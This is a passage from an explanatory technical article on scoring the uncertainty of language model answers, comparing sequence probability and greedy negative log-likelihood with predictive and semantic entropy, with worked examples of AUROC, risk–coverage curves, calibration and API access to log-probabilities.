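# Sequence probability as an uncertainty score for language model outputs, compared with entropy and learned selectors

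## What an uncertainty score is for and how it is tested

A large language model usually writes its wrong answers as fluently as its right ones. An uncertainty score is a number attached to each answer, used to rank answers by how likely they are to be right. Software can use the score to decide whether to show the answer, withhold it, try again, or pass the question to a more capable system. The score that needs the least extra computation comes from the probabilities the model already computes to generate text.

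The model writes in tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary: a short word, part of a longer one, a digit, a comma. At each step it computes, from the prompt and everything written so far, a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A decoding rule picks one, the program appends it, and the step repeats until the model emits a marker that ends the answer. Suppose a model, asked for the capital of Australia, gives probability 0.80 to "Can", then 0.99 to "berra", then 0.90 to stopping there. The probability of the whole answer is the product, 0.80 × 0.99 × 0.90, or about 0.71. For a prompt x and an answer of n tokens, Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Cascades*, write the general rule, which is the chain rule of probability, as

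p(y₁, …, yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

This product is the answer's sequence probability, the chance that the model would write exactly this string if it drew each token at random from its own probabilities. Its definition does not depend on whether the answer is true. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, call it too simple to assume that probable answers tend to be correct because models learn from mostly correct text. They cite a series of earlier studies in which searching harder for the most probable output made the output worse.

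*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) divides uncertainty scores into three families. Sequence probability and closely related scores use a single answer and its token probabilities. Entropy over possible answers measures how widely several sampled answers to the same question spread. A learned selector is an additional model, often a very small one, trained on answers already labelled right or wrong. The families also differ in how much computation they need. According to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026), a likelihood score requires one pass of the model per question, while semantic entropy requires one pass per sample plus the work of deciding which samples mean the same.

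### Three decisions that need a score

The most familiar use of an uncertainty score is selective answering, in which a system returns an answer only when the answer's score passes a threshold and otherwise abstains. Gupta and colleagues trace the idea to Chow's rule of 1970, under which a classifier declines to decide when the probability of its best guess is low. Because selective answering compares scores across different questions, a score can do well simply by being lower on hard questions than on easy ones.

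Telling easy questions from hard ones doesn't help a program pick the best of several answers to one question, because the difficulty is the same for all of them. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which a model answers two questions ten times each. On the first question, nine answers are right and all ten score 1. On the second, one answer is right and all ten score 0. If each right answer among the twenty is paired with each wrong one, and ties count as half, the right answer scores higher 90% of the time. Within either question the figure is 50%, because every pair is tied. Zenn and Geiping found a similar gap in real outputs. Sequence probability often predicted correctness across the questions of a benchmark, but predicted it poorly among repeated answers to one prompt.

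Scores are also used to control cost in a cascade, where a small model answers first and the system passes the question to a larger, more expensive model if the small model's score is low. Withholding a wrong answer, as in selective answering, always avoids an error, but escalating one helps only if the large model gets it right. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) therefore separates three prediction targets: whether the small model is wrong, whether the large model is right, and whether both are true, in which case escalation repairs the answer. Both models succeed on easy questions and fail on the hardest, so the repairable errors are on questions of intermediate difficulty. Escalating by a score that closely tracks difficulty sends the hardest questions to the large model first, which wastes compute because that model fails on them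 too.

Computing the score also adds to the system's cost. A cascade may need k small-model answers per question to compute the score, then escalate a fraction r of questions to a large model whose answers each cost γ times as much as a small-model answer. Pishehvar and colleagues show that this cascade costs less than calling the large model every time only when γ > k/(1 − r). With ten samples per question and 10% escalation, the large model must cost more than eleven times as much as the small one.

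*Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026), on automated marking, gives two conditions for sending low-confidence cases to a large model: the cases must really be harder for the small model, and the large model must do better on them. In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026) show that the benefit depends on the task. They paired small and larger models from three families (all under about 4 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards) on multiple-choice questions in four languages. They measured confidence as the gap between the small model's probabilities for its top two options. When half the questions were sent to the larger model, picking the low-confidence ones beat picking at random by 1.4 to 4.7 percentage points on reading comprehension and by 2.5 to 5.6 points on topic classification. On MMLU-ProX-Lite, a test of knowledge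 and reasoning, it brought no consistent gain. Accuracy there was 20 to 25% with the confidence score, because the small models were too often confident in wrong answers, whereas a router with perfect knowledge of both models' results would have reached 33 to 36%.

### Testing a ranking

To test a score, researchers run a model on questions with known answers, label each output right or wrong, and compare the scores with the labels. The labelling procedure is called the correctness function, and it can be anything from word overlap with a reference answer to a second language model acting as judge. Testing a score by building it into a system and seeing whether accuracy rises can mislead. Zhou and colleagues give an example in which four of five answers to a question agree on the same wrong result and score 1 each, while the fifth is right and scores 2. The score ranks the right answer above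 all the wrong ones, but a vote weighted by the scores still picks the wrong answer, 4 to 2.

The usual summary of a ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Santilli and colleagues describe it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a better score than a randomly chosen wrong one. For entropy, a better score is a lower one, because high entropy suggests a wrong answer. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) specifies that ties count as half. Guessing yields an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking yields 1.

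Suppose a system answers six questions. Its three right answers score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and its three wrong answers score 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. The AUROC is the fraction of right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher. The answer at 0.9 scores higher than all three wrong answers, and the answers at 0.7 and 0.4 each score higher than two, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78. If the system gives only its two highest-scoring answers, at 0.9 and 0.8, one is right and one is wrong. Its error rate is 50%, the same as if it had answered all six questions.

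Two quantities describe what happened. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those it answers. Lowering the threshold step by step traces out every combination on offer:

| Questions answered | Coverage | Wrong among them | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 33% | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 50% | 1 | 33% |
| 4 | 67% | 1 | 25% |
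| 5 | 83% | 2 | 40% |
| 6 | 100% | 3 | 50% |

Plotting these points gives the risk–coverage curve, which *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) credits to 2010 work by El-Yaniv and colleagues. A stricter threshold can raise the risk. Here, the risk is lower when four questions are answered than when two are, because one confidently wrong answer, scored 0.8, stays in the answered set at every threshold except the strictest.

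The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) summarizes the table in one number, and lower is better. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) notes that coverage on a finite test set moves in steps of one answer, so the area is the average of the selective risks, which is 0.33 here. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (2025) points out that an error near the top of the ranking raises the risk at many levels of coverage, and warns that two scores can have equal AUROC and very different numbers of high-confidence errors. The same six answers can show this if they are ranked differently. If the right ones score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 and the wrong ones 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2, AUROC is still 7/9, but the top two answers are now both right and AURC drops to 0.29.

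AURC also has a drawback, which is that it depends on the model's overall accuracy. Even a perfect ranking of these six answers would have an AURC of 0.19, because the three wrong answers must eventually be included, and a random order would average 0.50. Raw values from different models or datasets are therefore not comparable. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) describes rescaling AURC to fix this, so that a random ranking gets 0 and a perfect ranking gets 1. On that scale, the original six scores get about 0.55. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, instead report the excess over the perfect ranking's AURC, which here would be 0.14.

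### Calibration

Readers may take a score of 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, as a 90% chance that the answer is right. That is safe only if the score is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of answers scoring 0.9 are right, and likewise at every other level. The common measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into bins by score and averages the gap between mean score and accuracy in each bin, weighted by bin size. Gillis and Trappenberg caution that the result is sensitive to the bins. For the six answers, which exaggerate the effect, the error is 0.05 with a single bin, 0.08 with two bins split at 0.5, and 0.38 with a bin for each answer.

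The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each answer's score and its outcome, which is 1 for right and 0 for wrong. It needs no bins, and in the example it is 0.205. Its expected value is lowest when each answer's score equals the true probability that the answer is right, so it measures both calibration and how well the scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

A score can rank answers well and still be poorly calibrated, because AUROC and the risk–coverage curve depend only on the order of the scores. Dividing all six scores by ten leaves the AUROC at 7/9 and every entry in the table unchanged, but the scores now average 0.055 although half the answers are right. Conversely, giving every answer a score of 0.5 reduces calibration error to zero, because half the answers are right, but such a score cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

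Sequence probability is prone to the first of these faults because it measures the probability of one wording, and a correct fact usually has many wordings that share the probability between them. It also falls with length, since each additional token multiplies it by a number below 1. Thirty tokens with a probability of 0.8 each give a sequence probability of about 1 in 800, even if the sentence is true. The score may still rank answers well. In *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of question answering in conversation, the likelihood of the model's first answer had an AUROC near 0.85 despite a calibration error of 0.23.

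Confidence signals can have similar calibration errors but differ in resolution, which is the extent to which answers with different scores differ in how often they are right. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the confidence a model states in words, the agreement across its samples, and a signal from its internal activations. Their calibration errors were 0.036, 0.043 and 0.037, which are statistically indistinguishable, though each signal's pooled figure came from a different set of questions. In a finer breakdown of the Brier score, agreement had more than twice the resolution of stated confidence.

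*Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues, 2025) found the same problem when choosing among answers to one question. It compared four methods across nine models and four datasets. The best-calibrated method, with a calibration error of 0.005 after rescaling, was to have the model rate its own answer 0 or 1. Given a right and a wrong answer to the same question, however, this method scored the right one higher only 52.2% of the time. Length-normalised probability (the geometric mean of the token probabilities) was the worst calibrated, at 0.090, but scored the right answer higher 59.0% of the time. Part of the explanation is that calibration is measured across questions, while this test compares answers to the same question. A method that gives 0.95 to every answer to an easy question and 0.05 to every answer to a hard one can be perfectly calibrated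 but useless for choosing between answers.

When choosing an uncertainty score, the first consideration is how well it ranks answers. A strictly increasing rescaling, fitted on labelled answers, can correct poor calibration, but it can't improve a poor ranking because it preserves the order. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) gives a related reason for using AUROC, which is that the signals it compared were on different and often distorted scales.

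### What "reliable" could mean

The weakest claim one can make for an uncertainty score is that it does better than chance, meaning its AUROC exceeds 0.5 by more than sampling noise. Scores used in practice can fail even this test. Hossen and colleagues measured how well low confidence identified the errors that a larger model would correct, and found an average AUROC of 0.705 on topic classification, 0.612 on reading comprehension and 0.510 on MMLU-ProX-Lite.

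Choosing between uncertainty scores requires comparing them on the same answers with the same labels, and the score that does best may do so only under the conditions of the test. In *Not One Belief*, likelihood ranked the model's first answers far better than its stated confidence did, at about 0.85 against 0.564. After the user's next turn, stated confidence did better, at 0.729 against 0.630 for likelihood.

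An uncertainty score should also perform consistently across models and tasks, and an average can easily hide inconsistency. In Hossen and colleagues' experiment, the Qwen3 pair had an AUROC of 0.801 on topic classification but 0.499 on MMLU-ProX-Lite, with the same formula.

The most demanding sense is safety at a fixed error rate. For example, an operator decides that at most 5% of the answers shown may be wrong and sets a threshold to match. The limit must hold on new questions while the system still answers a useful share of them. This depends on whether the answers ranked most confident are correct. In the six-answer example, where the AUROC is 0.78, a 5% limit would let through only one answer. Phillips and colleagues found the same problem with Ministral 8B on biomedical questions. With entropy-based scores, which they take to include the average negative log-likelihood per token,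 the model could not get its error rate down to 15% without abstaining on nearly every question.

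## Computing a score from sequence probability

Suppose a model, asked for Australia's capital, has four possible answers: "Canberra" with probability 0.35, "Sydney" with 0.30, "It is Canberra" with 0.25 and "Melbourne" with 0.10. "Canberra" takes two tokens and "It is Canberra" takes four. Once the model has written the first token, every later token has probability 1, including the marker that ends the answer. The confidence score a program computes for this question depends on which answer it scores, which temperature it uses for the probabilities, which tokens it counts and how it combines their probabilities.

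### Which answer to score

Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at each step, so it writes "Canberra", whose sequence probability is 0.35. Programs usually store the negative of the natural logarithm, called the negative log-likelihood (NLL), because the product of many probabilities can become too small for a computer to represent. For an answer of n tokens,

NLL = −[ln p(y₁ | x) + ln p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + ln p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

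A lower negative log-likelihood (NLL) means more confidence, so the model is more confident in "Canberra", with an NLL of 1.05, than in "Melbourne", with 2.30. Aichberger, Schweighofer and Hochreiter (2024), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs*, named the NLL of the greedy answer G-NLL. Computing it requires only one answer, and it has no settings to tune.

If the program instead draws an answer at random from the model's probabilities, the score for the same question will be 0.35 on some runs and 0.10 on others. Beam search is a more thorough search for a probable answer. At each step, it extends all the partial answers it has kept, then keeps only the most probable few, such as five. Keeping more partial answers takes more computation.

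Aichberger and colleagues compared greedy decoding, random sampling and beam search on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. With each method they generated one output per question and used its NLL to predict errors. Greedy decoding gave a clearly better AUROC than random sampling, and beam search was only slightly better than greedy decoding. The entropy scores they used for comparison did not change with the decoding method, which suggests that the right-or-wrong labels referred to the same greedy answers throughout. If so, the test measures the quality of the score separately from the quality of the answer. In another experiment, they generated answers with a five-beam search and used those answers for both the labels and the scores. The average AUROC was slightly lower than with greedy answers, but the drop can't be attributed to the score because the labels had changed along with the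 answers.

An application that shows users sampled answers can report either the probability of the answer shown or that of the greedy answer. If the user sees "Melbourne", the first is 0.10 and the second is 0.35. The greedy answer's probability indicates how concentrated the model's answers to the question are. It does not depend on which answer is shown, so it would still be 0.35 if the user had seen "Canberra".

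### Which temperature the probabilities refer to

Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities before the program draws a token. At temperature T, a token v with original probability p(v) gets

p_T(v) = p(v)^(1/T) / Σᵤ p(u)^(1/T)

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities alone. At 0.5, the probability of "Canberra" rises from 0.35 to 0.43, and as the temperature approaches 0 it rises to 1. Greedy decoding picks the same token at every temperature, but the number attached to that token changes. Software that runs greedy decoding as "temperature 0" and reports probabilities after scaling would give every answer a perfect score.

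Changing the temperature can also reverse which of two questions scores higher. Suppose one question has two possible one-token answers at 0.50 each, while another has one answer at 0.45 and fifty-five others at 0.01 each. At temperature 1, the first question's greedy answer scores higher, 0.50 against 0.45. At temperature 0.5, it still scores 0.50, but the second question's greedy answer now scores 0.97. Temperature is therefore part of the score's definition, and scores computed at different temperatures are not comparable. The simplest choice is 1, because it uses the model's probabilities unchanged and requires no tuning.

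Software differs in whether it reports log-probabilities from before or after sampling adjustments. According to a forum answer, *Given a completion text for a fixed prompt text, how to calculate*, version 1 of vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, takes its log-probabilities before temperature scaling. A vLLM pull request (a proposed code change) makes one reporting mode return the values after scaling and after top-k and top-p filtering, which removes unlikely tokens and rescales the rest. A filter that kept only the two most likely first tokens would raise the probability of "Canberra" from 0.35 to 0.35/0.65, or 0.54.

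### Which tokens count

The chain rule gives the probability of a complete answer only if the product includes the end token. In the previous section's example, "Canberra" had a probability of 0.71 with the end token and would have 0.79 without it. The larger figure is the probability that the output begins with "Canberra", whatever follows. The argument for leaving the end token out is that its probability may be lower just because the model could add a full stop or a second sentence, which has little to do with whether Canberra is the capital. Either convention is usable, but counting the end token requires software that returns a probability for it.

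Formatting tokens pose a similar problem. Quotation marks, a label such as "Answer:" or the brackets of a structured format usually have probabilities close to 1, so they barely affect the product. They matter more when the model could have chosen a different format. In the running example, "Canberra" and "It is Canberra" differ only in format, and this accounts for the difference between 0.35 and 0.25.

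Dropping the formatting tokens from the calculation doesn't remove their influence, because each remaining probability is still conditional on them. If a program discards "It is" and scores only the last two tokens of "It is Canberra", the result is 1, because the model gives each of those tokens a probability of 1 after "It is". The score omits the 0.40 that the model gave to other cities. Asking for a bare answer in the prompt is safer because it leaves the model fewer formats to choose between.

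This effect is largest in reasoning models, which write a long chain of reasoning before the answer and condition the answer's tokens on it. Suppose the reasoning ends at Canberra in 60% of runs, Sydney in 30% and Melbourne in 10%, and the model then copies out its conclusion. The answer tokens will have a probability near 1 in every run, including the wrong ones. Counting the reasoning tokens as well gives the probability of one particular chain of reasoning, which depends mostly on its wording. The probability of the answer given only the question is a sum over every chain of reasoning that leads to it, and it can't be calculated from a single output.

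### Sum, mean or minimum

Adding the log-probabilities, as the NLL does, preserves the exact probability of the string but penalises length. Length-normalised probability removes the automatic penalty by averaging the log-probabilities before converting back:

length-normalised probability = exp(−NLL / n) = p(y | x)^(1/n)

The two scores rank answers of equal length in the same order, but they can rank answers of different lengths differently. In the running example, the raw score is higher for "Canberra" (0.35 against 0.25), while the length-normalised score is higher for "It is Canberra" (0.71 against 0.59).

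Bouchard and colleagues also define the minimum token probability, the lowest probability among the answer's tokens. It suits cases where one wrong token can make the whole answer wrong. In the running example it equals the raw score, because each answer has only one uncertain token.

| Score | "Canberra" | "It is Canberra" |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| NLL (lower is more confident) | 1.05 | 1.39 |
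| Length-normalised probability, end token left out | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Length-normalised probability, end token counted | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Minimum token probability | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The end token has a probability of 1, but it still changes the length-normalised scores because it adds 1 to the length. Any such token raises the average. A nine-token sentence with a sequence probability of only 0.10 would have a length-normalised probability of 0.77, whether or not it named the right city. Aichberger and colleagues argue against averaging on the grounds that most tokens are highly probable, so the average dilutes the few improbable ones, which carry more information about errors.

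The minimum token probability avoids this dilution but doesn't reflect how many tokens are doubtful. A ten-token answer with one token at 0.30 and nine at 0.99 has a sequence probability of 0.27, and one with all ten tokens at 0.88 has a sequence probability of 0.28. Both have a length-normalised probability of about 0.88, but their minimums are 0.30 and 0.88. The minimum is the better guide if the doubtful token is the name or number that decides whether the answer is right. If the doubt is only between two synonyms, the minimum wrongly flags the answer as doubtful.

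The minimum token probability is a natural score to try on computer code, since one wrong operator can break a program. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Entropy*, had five models write solutions to 1,055 Python problems and used various scores to predict which solutions would pass all their tests. Even within this one task, the minimum's advantage over sequence probability (apparently the length-normalised version) depended on the model. The minimum had a higher AUROC for the three Gemini models, by a wide margin for Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.762 against 0.580) and a narrow one for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (0.783 against 0.761). It did slightly worse for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, by about 0.02 each.

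Some scores also use the probabilities of tokens the model did not choose. Bouchard and colleagues tested the probability margin, which is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens at each step, averaged over the answer. It did worse than the minimum for the three Gemini models and better for the two GPT models. The margin requires the probability of at least one alternative token at every step, whereas the sum, mean and minimum require only the probabilities of the tokens in the answer.

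### The theoretical case for G-NLL

Researchers had used the probability of the most likely sequence as a baseline for some time without a theory to justify it. Aichberger and colleagues supplied one in 2024 and revised it for the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026. They start from scoring rules, which set the penalty for a probability forecast once the outcome is known. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster minimises the expected penalty by giving the true probabilities, as with the Brier score.

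To turn a scoring rule into a measure of uncertainty, take the model's distribution over whole answers as the forecast and a random answer from the same distribution as the outcome. The expected penalty measures how unpredictable the model's output is. Different rules give different measures:

- The logarithmic rule sets the penalty at −ln p(y), where y is the answer drawn. Its expected value is the entropy of the distribution.
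- The zero-one rule sets the penalty at 0 if the answer drawn is the most likely one, written y*, and at 1 otherwise. Its expected value is 1 − p(y* | x).

In the running example, the zero-one measure is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. The NLL of the most likely sequence, −ln p(y* | x), increases with this measure, so the two rank questions identically. This NLL is also called the min-entropy, and it is never larger than the Shannon entropy.

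The full argument involves more than one model. Let w be the model in use, and let w̃ stand for any other setting of its parameters, weighted by its probability given the training data. The answers come from w and the forecasts come from w̃. The expected penalty then splits into two parts:

total uncertainty = penalty when w forecasts its own answers + average extra penalty when w̃ forecasts them

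The part that involves w alone is the aleatoric uncertainty, which measures randomness in the model's own output. The extra penalty is the epistemic uncertainty, which measures how much doubt the training data leave about the right parameters. Averaging over all plausible versions of a model with billions of parameters is infeasible, so Aichberger and colleagues keep only the aleatoric part, as earlier work on entropy usually does. This is a substantial limitation, because the epistemic part is the one that would reflect gaps in the training data.

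Under the zero-one rule, the correct score is the sum of the log-probabilities of the most likely sequence, without length normalisation. Any proper scoring rule yields a measure of uncertainty, so entropy, which follows from the logarithmic rule, has the same theoretical standing as G-NLL. The choice between them must rest on how accurately each can be estimated and how well each predicts errors in practice.

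### Estimating the maximum

Aichberger and colleagues make the case on accuracy with a theorem about sample size. Suppose a program draws N answers from the model and wants an estimate within ε of the true value, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. To estimate the NLL of the most likely sequence, it takes the lowest NLL in the sample. To estimate the entropy, it takes the average NLL. The following sample sizes are sufficient:

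maximum: N ≥ (1/P) ln(1/δ)

entropy: N ≥ (b − a)² / (2ε²) × ln(2/δ)

P is the total probability of all answers whose log-probability is within ε of the highest, and a and b are the lowest and highest possible log-probabilities of an answer. The maximum is easy to estimate because sampling one answer close to the top is enough, whereas the average depends on every answer, including rare ones with very large NLLs.

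For the running example, take ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Only "Canberra" is within 0.1 of the top, so P is 0.35 and nine samples are enough for the maximum. The log-probabilities span ln(0.35/0.10), or 1.25, so the entropy formula gives 290 samples. Fewer samples would do in both cases. An exact calculation gives seven for the maximum, and a normal approximation gives about 50 for the entropy. The entropy therefore needs about seven times as many samples as the maximum in this case, while the two formulas suggest about thirty times as many.

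Sampling at a low temperature makes probable answers more frequent in the sample, which helps to find the most probable one. But estimating entropy from that sample requires reweighting the answers to correct for their distorted frequencies, and the sample size that guarantees an accurate estimate grows with the square of the largest weight.

The advantage shrinks if no small group of answers holds much of the probability. When the top group holds 1/800 of the probability, the formula for the maximum gives a sample size of about 2,400. This is more likely with long answers, which have many possible wordings, than with short ones. The theorem also assumes that log-probabilities have a finite range. It covers only the accuracy of the estimate for a given question, so a precise estimate of the maximum could still predict errors poorly.

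G-NLL doesn't actually use random samples, so the theorem does not cover it. Greedy decoding replaces a search for the most probable sequence with a choice of the most probable token at each step:

G-NLL = −Σₜ ln [maxᵥ p(v | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)]

Greedy decoding finds the most probable sequence in the running example, but it can miss it in other cases. Suppose the first-token probabilities were 0.40 for "It", 0.35 for "Canberra" and 0.25 for "Sydney", and that after "It" the model split evenly between "is Canberra" and "has to be Canberra". Greedy decoding would start with "It" and produce a sequence with probability 0.20, missing "Canberra" at 0.35. The greedy sequence can't be more probable than the most probable sequence, so G-NLL either equals the minimum NLL or overstates it.

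To test how often greedy decoding misses the most likely sequence, Aichberger and colleagues simulated random distributions small enough to list every sequence, with vocabularies of 20 or 100 tokens and lengths of two to four. Greedy decoding found the most likely sequence in every setting but one, where a search with two beams found it. Entropy estimates still varied widely after several samples. The simulation supports using greedy decoding for very short answers, but it provides no direct evidence for outputs of hundreds of tokens, where an early choice can rule out many sequences with higher probability.

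### Several wordings of one meaning

The zero-one rule treats every string as a separate outcome. If the most likely answer is "Canberra" and the model writes "It is Canberra", the penalty is 1, the same as for "Sydney". In the running example, the model gives the meaning "Canberra" a probability of 0.35 + 0.25 = 0.60, but the highest probability of any single sequence is 0.35.

This splitting can rank questions in the wrong order. Suppose another question asks for a year, and the model gives 0.40 to one year and spreads the remaining 0.60 over many others. A year written in digits has only one wording, so its sequence probability is 0.40, which ranks above Canberra's 0.35. Adding the probabilities of wordings with the same meaning reverses the order, because Canberra's total is 0.60 and the year's is still 0.40.

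Splitting probability among wordings can also change which answer ranks first. If the 0.60 for Canberra were divided equally among three wordings with different first tokens, each would have 0.20, and "Sydney" at 0.30 would be the most likely sequence. Greedy decoding would produce "Sydney" even though the model gave Canberra twice as much probability. Length normalisation does not fix this, because it does not add up the probabilities of wordings that share a meaning.

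Aichberger and colleagues acknowledge the problem and define a version of their measure that groups answers with the same meaning and takes the probability of the most likely group, which would be 0.60 in the example. They know of no efficient way to approximate it from one output. A program would have to sample several answers and decide which ones match, so G-NLL would lose its computational advantage over semantic entropy. Asking for short answers reduces the number of possible wordings, but more than one may remain.

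Even a correct sum over the wordings would describe only the model's distribution. Suppose the training text mostly called Sydney the capital of Australia, and the model gave "Sydney" a probability of 0.95. G-NLL would be about 0.05, which would indicate high confidence in a wrong answer. Aichberger and colleagues warn that low uncertainty does not guarantee correctness when training data are consistent but inaccurate. Restoring the epistemic part of the uncertainty would not solve this, because their framework defines the "true" model as the one that generated the training text and assumes that some parameter setting can match it. A model that matched it perfectly would reproduce the text's errors with the same frequency. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a low G-NLL goes with correct answers.

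### Access to token probabilities

G-NLL needs only the probability of each generated token, not the rest of the distribution. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can obtain these probabilities. Aichberger and colleagues write that the APIs of modern models typically provide them too, but by late 2026 the APIs for the newest OpenAI and Google models no longer did.

OpenAI's API still lets developers request the log-probability of each output token and those of the top alternatives, according to OpenAI's *Create a model response*. However, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, this works only when reasoning effort is set to "none", and developers must remove the log-probability options at any other setting. GPT-6 Astra, the company's most capable model, and GPT-6.1 Sol do not support "none", so they return no token probabilities. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do support it,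 which implies that they can return log-probabilities when reasoning is off.

The same rule covers the temperature setting, so a developer using GPT-6 Astra can't request greedy decoding either. Running Astra's answer through an open-weight model would give that model's probability for the text, not Astra's.

An API that supports log-probabilities may still fail to return them. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a January 2026 post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user who wanted confidence scores for classification labels reported getting an empty list of log-probabilities. The user had turned reasoning off, and the problem appeared only when the request also required output in a fixed JSON format.

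Google announced log-probabilities for Gemini models on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*), but withdrew them from newer models within about a year. Users reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests to Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had suddenly begun to fail, with an error message that the model did not support the feature. A developer, J_Kvt, asked on Google's forum whether this was a bug (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). The reply was that it was intended and that "logprobs are no longer returned for 3.X models". J_Kvt could still get them from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a user in the other thread reported losing them on the 2.5 models too.

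## Computing a score from entropy

G-NLL uses only the probability of the greedy answer. For the question about Australia's capital, it would be 1.05 whether the model divided the remaining 0.65 between two other cities or among a thousand. Entropy depends on the whole distribution. It is the average negative log-probability of an answer drawn at random from the model:

H = −Σ p(y | x) ln p(y | x)

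Predictive entropy is the sum over every string the model could write, measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. The four answers in the running example, with probabilities 0.35, 0.30, 0.25 and 0.10, contribute 0.37, 0.36, 0.35 and 0.23, for a total of 1.31 nats. Entropy is 0 when one answer has all the probability. It is highest when all answers are equally likely, which for four answers gives ln 4, or 1.39 nats.

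### Entropy at each token

Mean token entropy is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities at each step, averaged over one answer. Like G-NLL, it requires only one output, but it also requires the full list of probabilities at each step. If an API returns only the top few alternatives, the score can only be approximated.

In the running example, the first token has an entropy of 1.31 and every later token has an entropy of 0. Counting the end token, mean token entropy is 0.44 for "Canberra" (three tokens) and 0.26 for "It is Canberra" (five). The model is equally uncertain about the question in both cases, and only the divisor has changed. Baghaei Potraghloo, Heidari Sorkhehdizaj and colleagues (2026), in *Free Lunch Uncertainty*, object to the mean for this reason. By the chain rule, the entropy of whole answers is a sum:

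H = Σₜ (average of the entropy of token t over everything the model might have written before it)

The sum of token entropies along a single answer depends on how that answer begins. In the previous section's variant, the first token is "It" at 0.40, "Canberra" at 0.35 or "Sydney" at 0.25, and the model splits evenly between two continuations after "It". The first step has an entropy of 1.08. The split adds 0.69, but only in the 40% of runs that begin with "It", so the total is 1.36. Along one answer, the sum is 1.77 if the answer begins with "It" and 1.08 otherwise. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) call this sum the realized entropy in *LLM Probability Concentration*. Its average over many sampled answers approaches the predictive entropy, which is 1.36 here.

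### Entropy over whole answers

No program can list every string a model might write, so the usual estimate of predictive entropy comes from samples. The program draws M answers at temperature 1 and averages their NLLs:

H ≈ (NLL₁ + NLL₂ + … + NLL_M) / M

Long answers raise this average, so many implementations divide each NLL by the answer's length before averaging. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) interpret this as assuming that expected uncertainty does not depend on length. They consider the assumption reasonable for some tasks but doubtful for trivia questions with short reference answers, where longer answers may be more uncertain.

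### Entropy over meanings

Predictive entropy treats "Canberra" and "It is Canberra" as competing answers. Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy to remove this effect. It takes four steps:

1. Sample several answers to the question, such as ten.
2. Group the answers that mean the same.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group.
4. Compute the entropy of the group totals.

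In the running example, grouping the answers gives Canberra 0.60, Sydney 0.30 and Melbourne 0.10, and lowers the entropy from 1.31 to 0.90. Suppose the model is then asked for the capital of Kazakhstan and gives 0.35 to "Astana", 0.30 to "Almaty", 0.25 to "Shymkent" and 0.10 to "Karaganda". These are four different cities, so grouping changes nothing, and predictive and semantic entropy are both 1.31. The two questions have the same G-NLL and the same predictive entropy, but semantic entropy is lower for the Australian question, where the model favours one city more strongly.

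The grouping step uses two-way entailment, putting two answers together if each entails the other. One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Kuhn and colleagues tested for entailment with DeBERTa-large, a 1.5-billion-parameter classifier that labels a pair of texts as entailment, neutral or contradiction. They put the question before each answer because an answer like "Canberra" makes no claim on its own. They checked 300 of the classifier's decisions by hand and found that 92.7% were correct for TriviaQA and 95.5% for CoQA, a set of questions about short passages.

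Ten answers form 45 pairs, but the program usually needs fewer comparisons because it checks each new answer against only one member of each existing group. The shortcut assumes that if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. This is not always true of a real classifier's results, so the groups can depend on the order of the answers.

Published formulas for the final step differ. The one in *Semantic Uncertainty* averages −ln p over the groups, and Kuhn and colleagues call it unbiased. Read literally, with each group counted once, it gives 1.34 in the running example even after sampling has found all three meanings. Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, instead divide the group totals by their sum and weight each group by the result:

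semantic entropy ≈ −Σ p′(C) ln p′(C), where p′(C) = p(C) / (sum of p over all groups found)

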